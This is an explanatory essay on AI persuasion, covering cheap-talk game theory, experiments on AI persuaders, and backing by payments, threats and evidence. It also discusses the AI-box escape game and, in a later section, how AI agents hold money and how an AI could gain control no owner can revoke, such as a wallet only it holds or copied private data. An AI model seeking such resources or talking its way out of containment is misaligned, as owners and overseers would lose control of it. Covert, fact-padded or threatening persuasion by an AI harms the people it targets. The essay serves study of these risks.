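# Proofs, payments, services and threats as backing for AI persuasion

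## What is cheap talk, and should people ignore an AI's costless words?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. Most of it happens through chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn to write fluently from vast amounts of text. These chatbots can argue for almost any position, at almost no cost, in millions of conversations at once. A wary listener might discount such an argument because a dishonest speaker could have produced it as easily as an honest one.

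Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that cost nothing to send, that nobody can check and that bind nobody. They study it with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions. In the theory, a sender makes a claim or request and a receiver decides how to respond. The problem becomes interesting when the two want different things.

Suppose a customer asks the AI adviser on a bank's website what share of her savings to move into the bank's investment fund. The adviser has her age, income and debts, and can work out the share that would suit her best. The bank earns a fee on every pound in the fund, so it would like her to move more than that. The adviser is the sender and the customer is the receiver. The conflicting interest here belongs to the AI's human operator, the bank, but it could also be the AI's own if training had left it with a goal the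 customer does not share. The two cases are the same in the theory, because only the size of the gap between the sender's aim and the receiver's matters.

### The Crawford–Sobel model

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a receiver can learn from such a sender. In the usual textbook version of their model, the sender knows a number, the "state", that the receiver does not. The state is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the bank's customer, the state is the share of savings that suits her, from nothing to everything. The receiver wants to take an action equal to the state, while the sender wants the action to be higher by a fixed amount b, the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the one it wanted. Both sides know all of this, including b.

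If b is 0.1, the bank wants the customer to move ten percentage points more than suits her. The adviser cannot just tell her the right figure and have her act on it, because if she believed every figure, the adviser would serve the bank better by adding 0.1 to each. If she expected this and subtracted 0.1, the adviser would add 0.2, and so on without end, so exact figures are no use to her.

Vaguer statements can still be credible. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing only its own), the sender in effect divides the range of possible states into intervals and reports only which one contains the true state. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct one, so the theorem still holds.

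The position of the cuts follows from one condition. A receiver who hears only an interval does best to choose its midpoint. At a cut, the sender must be indifferent between the messages on either side, or it would misreport states close to the cut. So the action the sender wants there, which is the cut plus b, has to lie halfway between the two neighbouring midpoints. A little algebra turns this into a rule: each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. With N intervals the extra lengths add up to 2N(N − 1)b. They have to fit between 0 and 1 with some room left for the first interval, so an equilibrium with N intervals requires

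2N(N − 1)b < 1.

When b is 0.1, two intervals require 0.4 of extra length, which fits within the total of 1, but three require 1.2, which does not. Splitting the remaining 0.6 equally gives a lower interval of 0.3 and an upper one of 0.7, so the cut falls at 0.3. The adviser can say "a small share" when the right answer is below 30% and "a large share" when it is above, and the customer responds by moving 15% or 65%. At the cut, the bank would like the customer to move 40%, halfway between those two actions, so the adviser gains nothing by choosing the wrong phrase.

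Even this crude advice helps both the customer and the bank. A customer with no advice would move half her savings, with an average squared error of about 0.083. The two-phrase adviser reduces that error to 0.031. It also reduces the bank's average loss from 0.093 to 0.041, and that loss would fall to 0.010 if the customer could rely on exact figures. A biased sender is therefore worse off for not being believable, and would pay something to change that.

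At b = 0.25, the second of two intervals would fill the whole range, leaving no room for the first. At that bias or higher, the customer moves half her savings whatever the adviser says, and its messages carry no information. A bias of 0.05 allows three intervals, and a bias of 0.01 allows seven. When b is zero, the sender can report the state exactly and the receiver can act on it. So costless words can inform if the two sides want nearly the same thing. For example, a driver can usually believe a navigation app about a closed road because its maker gains little from sending cars the wrong way. Shared interests make informative talk possible but don't guarantee it. If a receiver ignores every message, the sender has no reason to choose its messages with care, and then the receiver is right to ignore them. That equilibrium exists at every value of b.

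### The case for ignoring a hostile AI

When the aims of an AI or its operator are far from the listener's, a rational listener asks how much more probable the message is if the claim is true than if it is false. This number is called the likelihood ratio, and the odds on a claim after hearing a message equal the odds before multiplied by the ratio. An adviser with a large enough bias would say "move everything" whether or not that suited the customer, so the ratio is 1 and her odds don't change. Eloquence does not help, because the adviser would be just as eloquent if the advice were bad. On this argument, superhuman skill at writing would give an AI no influence over people who knew it was hostile.

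The reasoning holds, but it rests on four assumptions:

- The receiver knows about the conflict of interest.
- The receiver cannot check anything the sender claims.
- The two meet only once, so the sender has no reputation to protect.
- Nothing comes attached to the words.

It also supposes that people respond to messages as the theory says they should, which researchers can test.

### How people respond to an AI's arguments

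*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders, run at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with the control group.

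| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a tool showing what the AI would have said | 9.7 |
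| AI systems | – | A prompt telling them to persuade with information | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best performers in most groups could win prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI average.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote replies of about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of less than two points either way. The limit also cut its factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the human and AI groups, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion very well, and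 better than the number of accurate claims did.

This is hard to reconcile with an audience that treats words as cheap talk, because such an audience would find 37 unsupported assertions no more persuasive than 12.

The fourth experiment involved real money. Participants talked either to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The sums are tiny, and the effects faded. When the researchers returned in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, they detected no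 effect on a new decision to donate.

Participants in these experiments did not learn whether their partner was a person or a machine, and they had no special reason to think it was hostile. The results show that people do not ignore costless words in general, but they do not show how people respond when they know about the conflict of interest.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested something closer to that. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. With no notice, the chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points out of 100. A prominent label saying that the content came from an AI made no real difference (13.1 points), unsurprisingly, since at least 98% of people in every group already knew. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal,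 and their attitudes moved by 6.3 points. Knowing the sender's purpose thus removed about half of the effect, but it should have removed nearly all of it if the simple argument were right.

Experiments on conspiracy beliefs gave similar results. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued people out of such beliefs, and telling them beforehand that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a halving like the one in the campaign experiment. The effect did drop sharply when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. So the participants discounted bare talk, roughly as they should according to the theory, but they still responded to facts, even when told that the AI would try to persuade them.

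People might learn to ignore a bad adviser after repeated meetings. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after each one. In the fifth conversation it still persuaded 61% of them, compared with about 40% expected by chance. A model that had always been right persuaded 95%, so the students did learn from the wrong answers, though less than they might have. When participants never saw the correct answers, an always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and an always-right one 38%. Even the students who realised their adviser was unreliable could not tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead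 them, and the case for ignoring a hostile AI depends on knowing which.

Outside experiments, people have a simpler defence: they can avoid the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation, which the researchers assigned to another group, moved it by 21 points. Since a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate, Velez and co-authors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, had argued a week earlier that the strong results from studies were not showing up in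 the world. The covert campaign is still an awkward case for the theory, which implies that people who don't know about a conflict of interest are the least protected. These participants didn't know, yet their opinions hardly moved, perhaps because economic policy seldom came up.

### Why factual claims are only partly cheap talk

People who respond to facts from a known advocate may be behaving more sensibly than the simple argument allows, because they can check some of those facts. A customer can look up the fee when the bank's adviser says that the fund charges 0.4% a year, but she has no way to check its claim that the fund "feels right for someone like you".

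Economic theory has mostly modelled verifiable information and cheap talk separately, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts the models into these two families. In the first, which goes back to two 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, information is verifiable, so a sender can stay silent but cannot lie. The second is the cheap-talk family of Crawford and Sobel. Most real conversation falls somewhere between the two, and Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, models this middle ground. The sender can talk freely but also sends a second kind of message that is costly to falsify. As that cost approaches zero, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk.

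A chatbot operator's expected loss from a lie depends on how often people check and how much the operator loses when caught. Suppose an adviser would quote a low fee 95% of the time when the fee is low, but only 19% of the time when it is high, because the lie might be exposed. The likelihood ratio is then 5, so a customer who started at even odds should, after hearing a low quote, think a low fee five times as likely as a high one. If nobody ever checks, the adviser would quote a low fee just as often when the fee is high, and the ratio falls to 1.

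People seem to rarely check an AI's claims, at least within the chat. A Rutgers University study covered 3.9 million ChatGPT conversations from about 74,000 people in the United States. Users disputed the answer in 1.6% of conversations about politics, law and government, and asked for supporting evidence in 0.22%, according to *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟*, a report by the Lebanese broadcaster Al Jadeed. These figures would miss anyone who looked things up elsewhere, as some users may have. People who don't check are poor at noticing false claims. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, listeners' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

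The temptation to pad an argument is real too. An earlier experiment, which LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* summarises, checked nearly half a million claims by chatbots. The arguments with the most facts in them persuaded best, and they also tended to be less accurate. (True claims can mislead as well, if the sender picks them carefully.)

A sender who faces a more careful audience, or whose claims nobody can look up, needs backing: something beyond the words that gives the receiver a reason to believe or comply. What an AI can offer depends on whose resources it uses. They may belong to a human operator, or an owner may have delegated them to the AI and be able to take them back, or they may lie beyond any human's power to revoke. The main kinds of backing are these:

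- verifiable evidence, such as a mathematical proof, which the receiver can check without trusting the sender
- a demonstration, such as a run of correct predictions, from which the receiver infers ability or reliability
- a costly signal, an act that honest senders can afford more easily than dishonest ones, such as posting a bond that the sender forfeits if the claim proves false
- a payment in return for belief, attention or action
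- a useful service, along with the dependence that may grow out of it
- a threat to impose a loss on a receiver who does not comply
- the voice of a person or institution that the receiver already trusts

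## How do proofs, payments and threats differ from arguments?

A proof, a run of correct predictions or the word of a trusted institution can lead someone to act by changing what they believe. Payments, services and threats change what the receiver gains or loses, so they can work even on people who still think the claim is false. Arguments are like proofs in that they work by changing beliefs, but the receiver usually has to take more of an argument on trust.

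### One decision, two routes

Suppose an AI sales agent, run by a wholesaler, tells a shopkeeper that a new product will sell well. If she stocks it, she gains £100 if the claim is true and loses £100 if it is false. She gives the claim a 20% chance, so the expected value of stocking the product (the average outcome, weighted by probability) is

0.2 × £100 − 0.8 × £100 = −£60.

She turns it down. To persuade her by changing her belief, the agent has to raise her estimate to 50%, where the possible gain and loss balance. That means moving her odds from 1 to 4 (20%) up to 1 to 1 (50%), which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Sales figures from similar shops might be enough. A proof, if the claim allowed one, would take her estimate close to 100% and make stocking the product worth nearly £100 to her.

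The agent could also leave her estimate unchanged and pay her £60 to stock the product. Or it could tell her that the wholesaler will cancel a discount worth £60 to her if she refuses. If she is certain that the payment or penalty will follow, either one makes her indifferent between stocking the product and refusing, and a slightly larger one would lead her to stock it.

| What the agent adds | Her estimate | Value of stocking | Value of refusing |
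|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | −£60 | £0 |
| Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 | 50% | £0 | £0 |
| A certain payment of £60 | 20% | £0 | £0 |
| A certain penalty of £60 for refusing | 20% | −£60 | −£60 |

The payment and the penalty give her equally strong reasons to agree, but the penalty leaves her £60 worse off whatever she does.

The strength of evidence the agent needs depends on how sceptical the person is, while the payment it needs also depends on the stakes. If the shopkeeper had started at 1%, the agent would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99, but a payment of £98 would be enough, and it would never have to pay more than £100, the most she can lose. If she had started at 20% but the stakes were £100,000 each way, the payment would rise to £60,000 while the likelihood ratio stayed at 4. Money is therefore better suited to small requests made to very sceptical people,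 and evidence to large requests. The agent can also combine them. At the original stakes, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise her estimate from 20% to one in three and cut the payment she needs to about £33.

A payment cannot buy belief directly. Someone can pay the shopkeeper to say she believes in the product, but she can't decide to believe in it because she was paid. This matters when the sender wants, for example, a safety inspector's honest opinion rather than a signature. A belief can also lead the receiver to give money without being paid. In the fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI gave donors nothing and was instructed to share concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

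### When the receiver doubts the promise

A promise to pay is only words. If the shopkeeper thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent will pay, a promised £60 is worth £30 to her, and the agent has to promise £120 for the offer to be worth £60. At 25% it has to promise £240. Raising the offer may not help, because a very large promise can look less believable than a small one.

A threat depends on its target believing both that the penalty will follow if she refuses and that it won't if she agrees. Suppose the penalty is £200, and she puts its chance at 50% if she refuses and 20% if she agrees. Agreeing then reduces her expected loss by (0.5 − 0.2) × £200, or £60, so the threat gives her no more incentive to agree than a £60 penalty that she was sure would follow only if she refused. Blackmailers have the same problem when their victims suspect they will publish the secret anyway. Unlike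 a promised payment, a threat doesn't have to be carried out when it works, so senders are tempted to make empty threats and people have a reason to doubt threats.

With a payment or a threat, the receiver no longer has to believe that the product will sell, but she does have to believe that the sender will follow through. That belief is often easier to establish, since the sender can pay in advance or leave the money with a third party.

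An offer of payment can count as evidence against the claim. The shopkeeper may wonder why anyone would pay her to stock a product that sells well. If she thinks sellers of bad products make such offers twice as often as sellers of good ones, her odds fall from 1:4 to 1:8. Her estimate drops from 20% to 11%, and the payment she needs rises from £60 to about £78. A guarantee avoids this. If the agent promises to cover £75 of her loss if the product fails, she is indifferent between stocking it and not at her original 20%, and a seller whose product does sell pays nothing.

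### Why the AI-box rules ban real payments

An experimenter who wants to know how far words alone can persuade someone has to rule out payments and threats. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, did this in his 2002 rules for the AI-box experiment. He was arguing with people who thought a superhuman AI would be safe if its makers kept it sealed inside a computer and communicated with it only by text. In the experiment, one person plays the AI and another plays a gatekeeper who can release it. They type to each other for an agreed minimum time (two hours in the first two tests), and the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets the AI out.

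In Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, the AI player may not offer the gatekeeper anything real, such as $100 after the game, or hire thugs to threaten them. Yudkowsky calls such tactics creative but says they are not what the test is about. The claim in dispute was that a superhuman AI could take over a human mind "through a text-only terminal". The only real payment is a small sum that the AI player gives the gatekeeper for holding out ($10 in the first test, $20 in the second). Yudkowsky played the AI in both tests, got out each time and has refused to explain how.

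Inside the story, the AI may offer anything. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can reply "here it is", and both players treat the cure as real. The AI player also makes up the results of any tests the gatekeeper runs. The gatekeeper's character can therefore face bribes, threats and proofs, while the gatekeeper's player receives only words.

This makes the game an imperfect guide to a real AI, which might have a real cure to trade. A real cure would be a far stronger inducement than an imaginary one, but a real gatekeeper could also have a laboratory test it and refuse the deal if it failed. Yudkowsky himself describes the results as anecdotal.

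### The Manifold market

An informal experiment in 2025 did allow real payments. It took place on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events and each market's creator decides how to settle it. When Manifold asked Yudkowsky how to measure superhuman persuasion, he proposed, apparently in jest, a market that its creator would settle as NO unless an AI persuaded them to settle it as YES. The writer of Manifold's newsletter created such a market, but had the site's human users do the persuading, as a benchmark for later comparison with AI.

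The creator promised to try very hard to settle the market as NO. Traders could try anything short of violence or other crimes, and the creator warned them that any bribes would probably become public. Traders on both sides stood to gain if the market settled their way, so both had a reason to apply pressure.

A couple of hundred traders took part. Offers of play money failed because the creator already had plenty. When traders threatened to leave bad ratings, the creator publicly refused to negotiate. Others threatened to eat large amounts of meat to spite vegans, or to cut off their own toes.

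Charity was more promising because many Manifold users belong to or sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its donations. The creator conceded that $10,000 in donations that would not otherwise be made would certainly be enough. That seemed like a lot for such a small market, but several traders made large pledges on the last day of June. Donations came to about $4,000, and the creator settled the market as YES. The donors kept their promises, though the creator guessed that about half the money might have gone to charity anyway.

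Personal appeals mattered too. One trader wrote to the creator every day, switching between aggressive and conciliatory messages, and used AI to produce more of them and to find personal details in the creator's online posts. He eventually met the creator at a forecasting meetup and was quite pleasant in person. He had a side bet with his son on the result, and his last pitch was that the decision would become part of his family's lore. The creator gave him most of the credit and said afterwards that the positive and negative methods had been equally persuasive.

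This is a weak measurement because it involved only one person, who named a price and then accepted less than half of it. One critic objected that anybody willing to spend $4,000 could buy the result, and that a more stubborn creator would have reached the opposite conclusion. The crowd was also unusual, since few audiences would respond to such a challenge by giving to charity. The creator accepted that the bar could have been higher, but had initially estimated an 80% chance of resolving the market as NO. So many people tried so many things at once that nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the pledges and how much from the personal appeals.

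The creator also concluded that AI was not yet superhuman at persuasion. A contest among humans could not show that, and later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest the opposite.

A more useful observation is that payments invite counter-offers. The experiment's creator noticed that the harder one side pushed, the harder the other pushed back, and that either could offer a bribe. A critic replied that peer pressure works the opposite way, because each person who urges someone to drink encourages others to join in.

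### Is an AI persuading when it spends a human's money?

Readers and the experiment's creator also argued about what counts as AI persuasion. One reader thought that an AI with $10,000 would have successfully bribed the creator. The creator asked whether the AI or the cash would deserve the credit, and suggested measuring an AI's persuasion per dollar. Another reader thought that bribery missed the point, since a briber's money runs out while an AI can produce words for huge numbers of people at little cost.

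The shopkeeper's case shows one way to divide the credit between payment and argument. If the sales agent pays her £60 and she agrees, the money explains the whole result, and anyone could have delivered it. If the agent first raises her estimate to one in three and then pays £33, its evidence has saved the wholesaler £27. Finding out what someone wants also takes skill. On Manifold, for example, charitable donations swayed a creator who had no use for more play money.

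It makes sense to leave money out when measuring an AI's skill with words, as Yudkowsky did, but to count it, whoever earned it, when judging what an AI could get people to do. An AI with a $10,000 budget has more influence than the same AI without one, but the owner has delegated that control and can take the budget back.

### Persuasion, manipulation, exchange and coercion

Philosophers draw finer distinctions between kinds of influence, partly because they want to know which kinds are wrong. Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas (2024) define rational persuasion by four conditions: the persuader brings someone to adopt an attitude, does so only by giving reasons for it, succeeds because that person recognises some of those reasons, and intends all of this. Even if an AI has no intentions, an operator who uses it as a tool can meet the last condition. A payment does not count as rational persuasion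 when the attitude is a belief, because £60 is a reason to stock a product but not a reason to think it will sell.

Manipulation is harder to define. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, places it in relation to rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and finds that philosophers still lack a broad theory of it. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define it as covertly exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions. They count manipulation, but not coercion, as a kind of persuasion. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are obvious, yet most people would call them manipulative. Other theories therefore define manipulation as trickery or as pressure. The Manifold trader who talked about his family's lore hid nothing, so his appeal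 could count as manipulation only if open pressure does.

The encyclopedia also discusses a surgeon who describes an operation to patients as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that more of them then choose it. The two figures are equivalent, so the wording gives patients no new evidence and doesn't change what they stand to gain or lose. Some manipulation therefore uses neither of the shopkeeper's two routes, and instead changes how people weigh what they already know.

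In an exchange, one party offers a benefit in return for an action, and the other can refuse and be no worse off than before. Coercion usually involves a threat. According to Anderson's *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010), most philosophers have followed Robert Nozick's 1969 account, in which one person puts pressure on another's will by threatening them. A shopkeeper who turns down a £60 payment loses nothing, but if she defies a threat of a £60 penalty, she loses £60.

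What counts as "worse off" is not always clear, however. Nozick compared a proposal with the normal course of events. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before, but is only making them a poorer offer. Cancelling the wholesaler's discount looks like a threat if a contract entitles the shopkeeper to it, but if the discount was a favour, the wholesaler may just be offering her less.

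Anthropic drew such a line in the constitution it published in January 2026 to guide its Claude models. Claude may appeal to people's self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but may not use bribery to convince them that something is true. Claude could tell the shopkeeper that the product would make her money, if Claude had good grounds to think so, but could not pay her to agree that the product would sell. The constitution describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and Claude may not always behave that way.

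A truthful warning is harder to classify because it can be evidence, a threat or both. An AI that tells someone "thieves have your password and will empty your account unless you change it" is giving evidence, because the thieves would strike whether or not it spoke. If its operator employed the thieves, the same sentence would be a threat. A debt collector's chatbot that truthfully says its owner will sue is both giving evidence and making a threat, since it informs the debtor of a loss that its own operator will impose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* likewise counts "violators will be prosecuted" as a threat, even when it is true.

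Threats differ from warnings even when both are false. Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that a believable bluff is likely to be more wrong than a false warning about harm from some other source, and wrong in a different way.

A free sample can fall into several categories at once. If the wholesaler's agent sends the shopkeeper ten free units, she can see whether they sell, so they give her evidence. They are also worth money, but she keeps them whatever she decides, so they are a gift rather than part of an exchange. If she places an order only because she feels she owes the agent something, the sample has worked much like a guilt trip, even if nobody intended it to.

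## What do AI systems control that could back their words?

Nearly everything an AI can offer today belongs to a person or a company that can take it back. If a wholesaler's AI sales agent promises a shopkeeper £60 to stock a product, her trust in the promise should depend on whose money it is and who could stop the payment.

### Ownership and control

The wholesaler might decide to pay the £60 and have the agent write the message, in which case the wholesaler controls the money and the agent supplies only the words. Or the wholesaler might give the agent a £500 budget and let it choose which shopkeepers to pay. This is delegated control, because the wholesaler can still cut the budget at any time. An agent would have independent control if no human could readily stop it from spending, for example because it held the only key to a cryptocurrency wallet and ran on a computer that nobody could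 find. The first two cases can be hard to separate in practice, because an owner who approves every payment without reading it has delegated the decision, even if the settings require approval.

The agent still owns nothing, because the law does not treat AI systems as persons. It cannot hold property, sign a contract in its own name or answer in court for a broken promise. If the £60 never arrives, the shopkeeper has to pursue the wholesaler. The terms of RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people, state that the client behind an agent is responsible for what it does and must pay anyone it hires, according to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains*. JURIST's legal commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that this client is usually a company or a developer who connected the agent to the site. Having an owner probably makes an agent's promises easier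 to believe, since there is somebody to sue. An AI that nobody could switch off would be freer to spend, but people might have less reason to trust it to pay.

Computing power matters more than the other resources because the agent needs it to run. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, published an email in which an agent said it had full control of a rented server, a wallet holding $4.75, a metered budget for using its model, and 24 hours to bring the wallet up to $10 (Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*). If that account is true, the agent could do what it liked on the server, but whoever paid for the server and the model could end the project by no longer paying.

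Private information works differently, because nobody can take back a copy. A bank can cut off its AI adviser's access to customer files, but that won't recover any files the adviser has already sent somewhere else.

| Resource | What an owner can delegate | Who can withdraw it | What independent control would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | A card, or a wallet with a balance | The owner, and for a card also the bank | A wallet whose only key the AI holds |
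| Accounts | Access to email or a shop login | The account holder or the provider | An account that no provider can close |
| Computing power | A server and a budget for running the model | Whoever pays for the server or owns it | Machines that nobody will switch off |
| Private information | Files, messages, customer records | The owner, but only until the AI copies them elsewhere | A copy out of the owner's reach |
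| Services | Search, maps, payment systems | The provider | Substitutes that the AI runs itself |

### How an agent pays someone

The simplest way for an AI agent to pay is with a card. The owner gives the agent the number of a card, preferably a prepaid one with a low limit, and the agent enters it on a shop's payment page. The owner can freeze the card, and the bank can refuse the payment. If something goes wrong afterwards, the owner can dispute the charge and may get the money back.

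A cryptocurrency wallet has a private key instead of a card number, and anyone who can sign with the key can send the money. The owner has to decide how much the agent may spend, on what, and whether a person must approve each payment. The agent then needs a way to agree a price with the seller. One such method is x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created. It takes its name from a code in the web's basic protocol that means "payment required". Cloudflare's *x402* sets out the steps, which look like this for an agent buying a market report:

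1. The agent asks the seller's server for the report.
2. The server replies with the code 402, a price, the currency it accepts and an address to pay.
3. The agent signs a payment with the wallet's key and sends its request again with the signature attached.
4. The server checks the signature and settles the payment on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers share. It can have another company, known as a facilitator, do either job.
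5. The server sends the report.

The agent needs no account with the seller. Coinbase's *How it works* lists USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, as the usual means of payment. Fireblocks' *x402 concepts* describes a version in which a signature covers one transfer of a specific amount, so the seller can't reuse it to take more. Coinbase also lets a buyer authorise a maximum and pay only for what it uses. Fireblocks, which stores cryptocurrency for businesses, has its agents sign through a vault, where the vault's owner can impose limits.

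The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source software, announced in April that it was setting up a body to run x402. It says the body had 40 members by July, including Google, Visa and Mastercard. Their membership does not show how much agents spend. x402 is also one of at least two competing standards, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026).

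A seller may also want to know whether the agent's owner agreed to the purchase. Google published its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 to address this. If the owner is present, they sign a digital "mandate" for a particular basket of goods at a particular price. If not, they sign one in advance with conditions, such as a maximum price, and the agent can buy anything that meets them. The signed record helps settle later disputes over who authorised what. The protocol works with both cards and digital currencies, so the chance of getting money back depends on which the agent used.

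OpenAI's Dots, personal agents for consumers that launched in September 2026, can send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, Fortune reported in December. The user can later disconnect those accounts.

Paying a person for work adds another problem, because neither side wants to go first. RentAHuman uses escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the job is finished. The client describes the task and the proof it wants, then chooses a worker or lets its agent choose. The worker does the job and sends the proof, and the client checks it and releases the money. The site adds an 18% fee, so a $100 job costs the client $118, according to Clubic.

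Escrow shows the worker that the money exists, but not that the client will approve the work. In March 2026, a bot called Klawfman offered $270 on RentAHuman for returning a lobster to the sea. A content creator named Alvarez did it and filmed the release underwater. The bot wrote that the $270 had left escrow, while Alvarez complained of two days' work without pay. Futurism's *Liberation Day* could not establish which account was right. The bot's human handlers said they had sent the money but that the site "barely works for human users".

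| Method | Who can block the payment | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Card | The cardholder or the bank | The bank, if the cardholder wins a dispute |
| x402 with USDC | Whoever controls the wallet, or the facilitator | Nobody, though the seller can send a refund |
| Google's protocol | The owner, by refusing to sign a mandate | Depends on the card or currency behind it |
| Escrow | The client, by not approving the work, or the site | Usually only the worker, once the money is out |

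### Are AI agents really hiring people?

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 and advertised more than 787,000 worker profiles by December. Profiles are free to create, so their number is a poor measure of how much work is available. Two studies looked at the jobs.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 public listings on the site on 20 February, about two weeks after it opened. Clients had posted 99 (32.7%) through the connections meant for software rather than the website. One account posted 20 listings with a typical gap of 28 seconds, too fast for someone typing them by hand. But a person can write a script that posts listings, so an AI did not necessarily decide to offer all 99 jobs. AI agents may also have posted some of the other listings, since software can operate an ordinary web page.

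The median advertised price was $25. Some of the jobs were harmless, such as photographing a glacier with location data attached or delivering an item to someone in Barcelona at an exact time. One account asked for a 3D designer to make it a robot body for $90. Other jobs looked like fraud, such as opening Gmail accounts in bulk for $12 to $15 each or posing as a software engineer in job interviews for $60 an hour. One automated system asked workers to phone a public library and sent their answers directly to its own software.

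In the second study, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, YeckehZaare (2026), *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, gathered 981 listings on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman, and kept the 779 that offered a real task. The site labelled the client as an agent or bot in 72 of these (9%) and as a human in 676. These labels are a poor guide to who is hiring. In February the site labelled the client as human in 300 of 303 listings, including every one that had come in through the software connections. The 9% figure therefore doesn't show that the agents' share had fallen from a third to a tenth.

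YeckehZaare focused on what workers had to do to prove they had finished. About 58% of the tasks required written confirmation, 37% photographs, 27% video and 31% proof of the worker's identity. Nearly half required doing something in the physical world. That share was higher for clients labelled as agents or bots (75%) than for those labelled human (45%), as one might expect if software hires people for what it cannot do itself. However, the 72 listings came from only 20 client names, and 30 of the listings were for field research, so YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis. Proof is also demanded mostly from workers, who may have to show an identity document to a client whose own label nobody has verified.

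The site had far more workers than work. In February it reported 539,000 registered workers, but its 303 listings had room for only 12,049, or one place for every 45 workers. Few of those places led to a job. Mehta and Deshkumar give a fill rate of 0.8%, although another count in their paper implies about 2.4%. Of 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no worker hired. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, did so, sent a screenshot, and never heard back or got paid.

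Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, had a similar experience. According to Futurism's *Boss Moves*, Rogers got no offers at $20 an hour and still none after lowering the rate to $5. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes what happened next. Rogers applied for a $10 job tweeting about a podcast and got no reply. An agent called Adi offered $110 for delivering flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, then sent ten messages in 24 hours when Rogers hesitated. A third job, putting up flyers for 50 cents each, fell through because the flyers weren't ready. After two days Rogers had earned nothing, and every task had been an advertisement for an AI startup.

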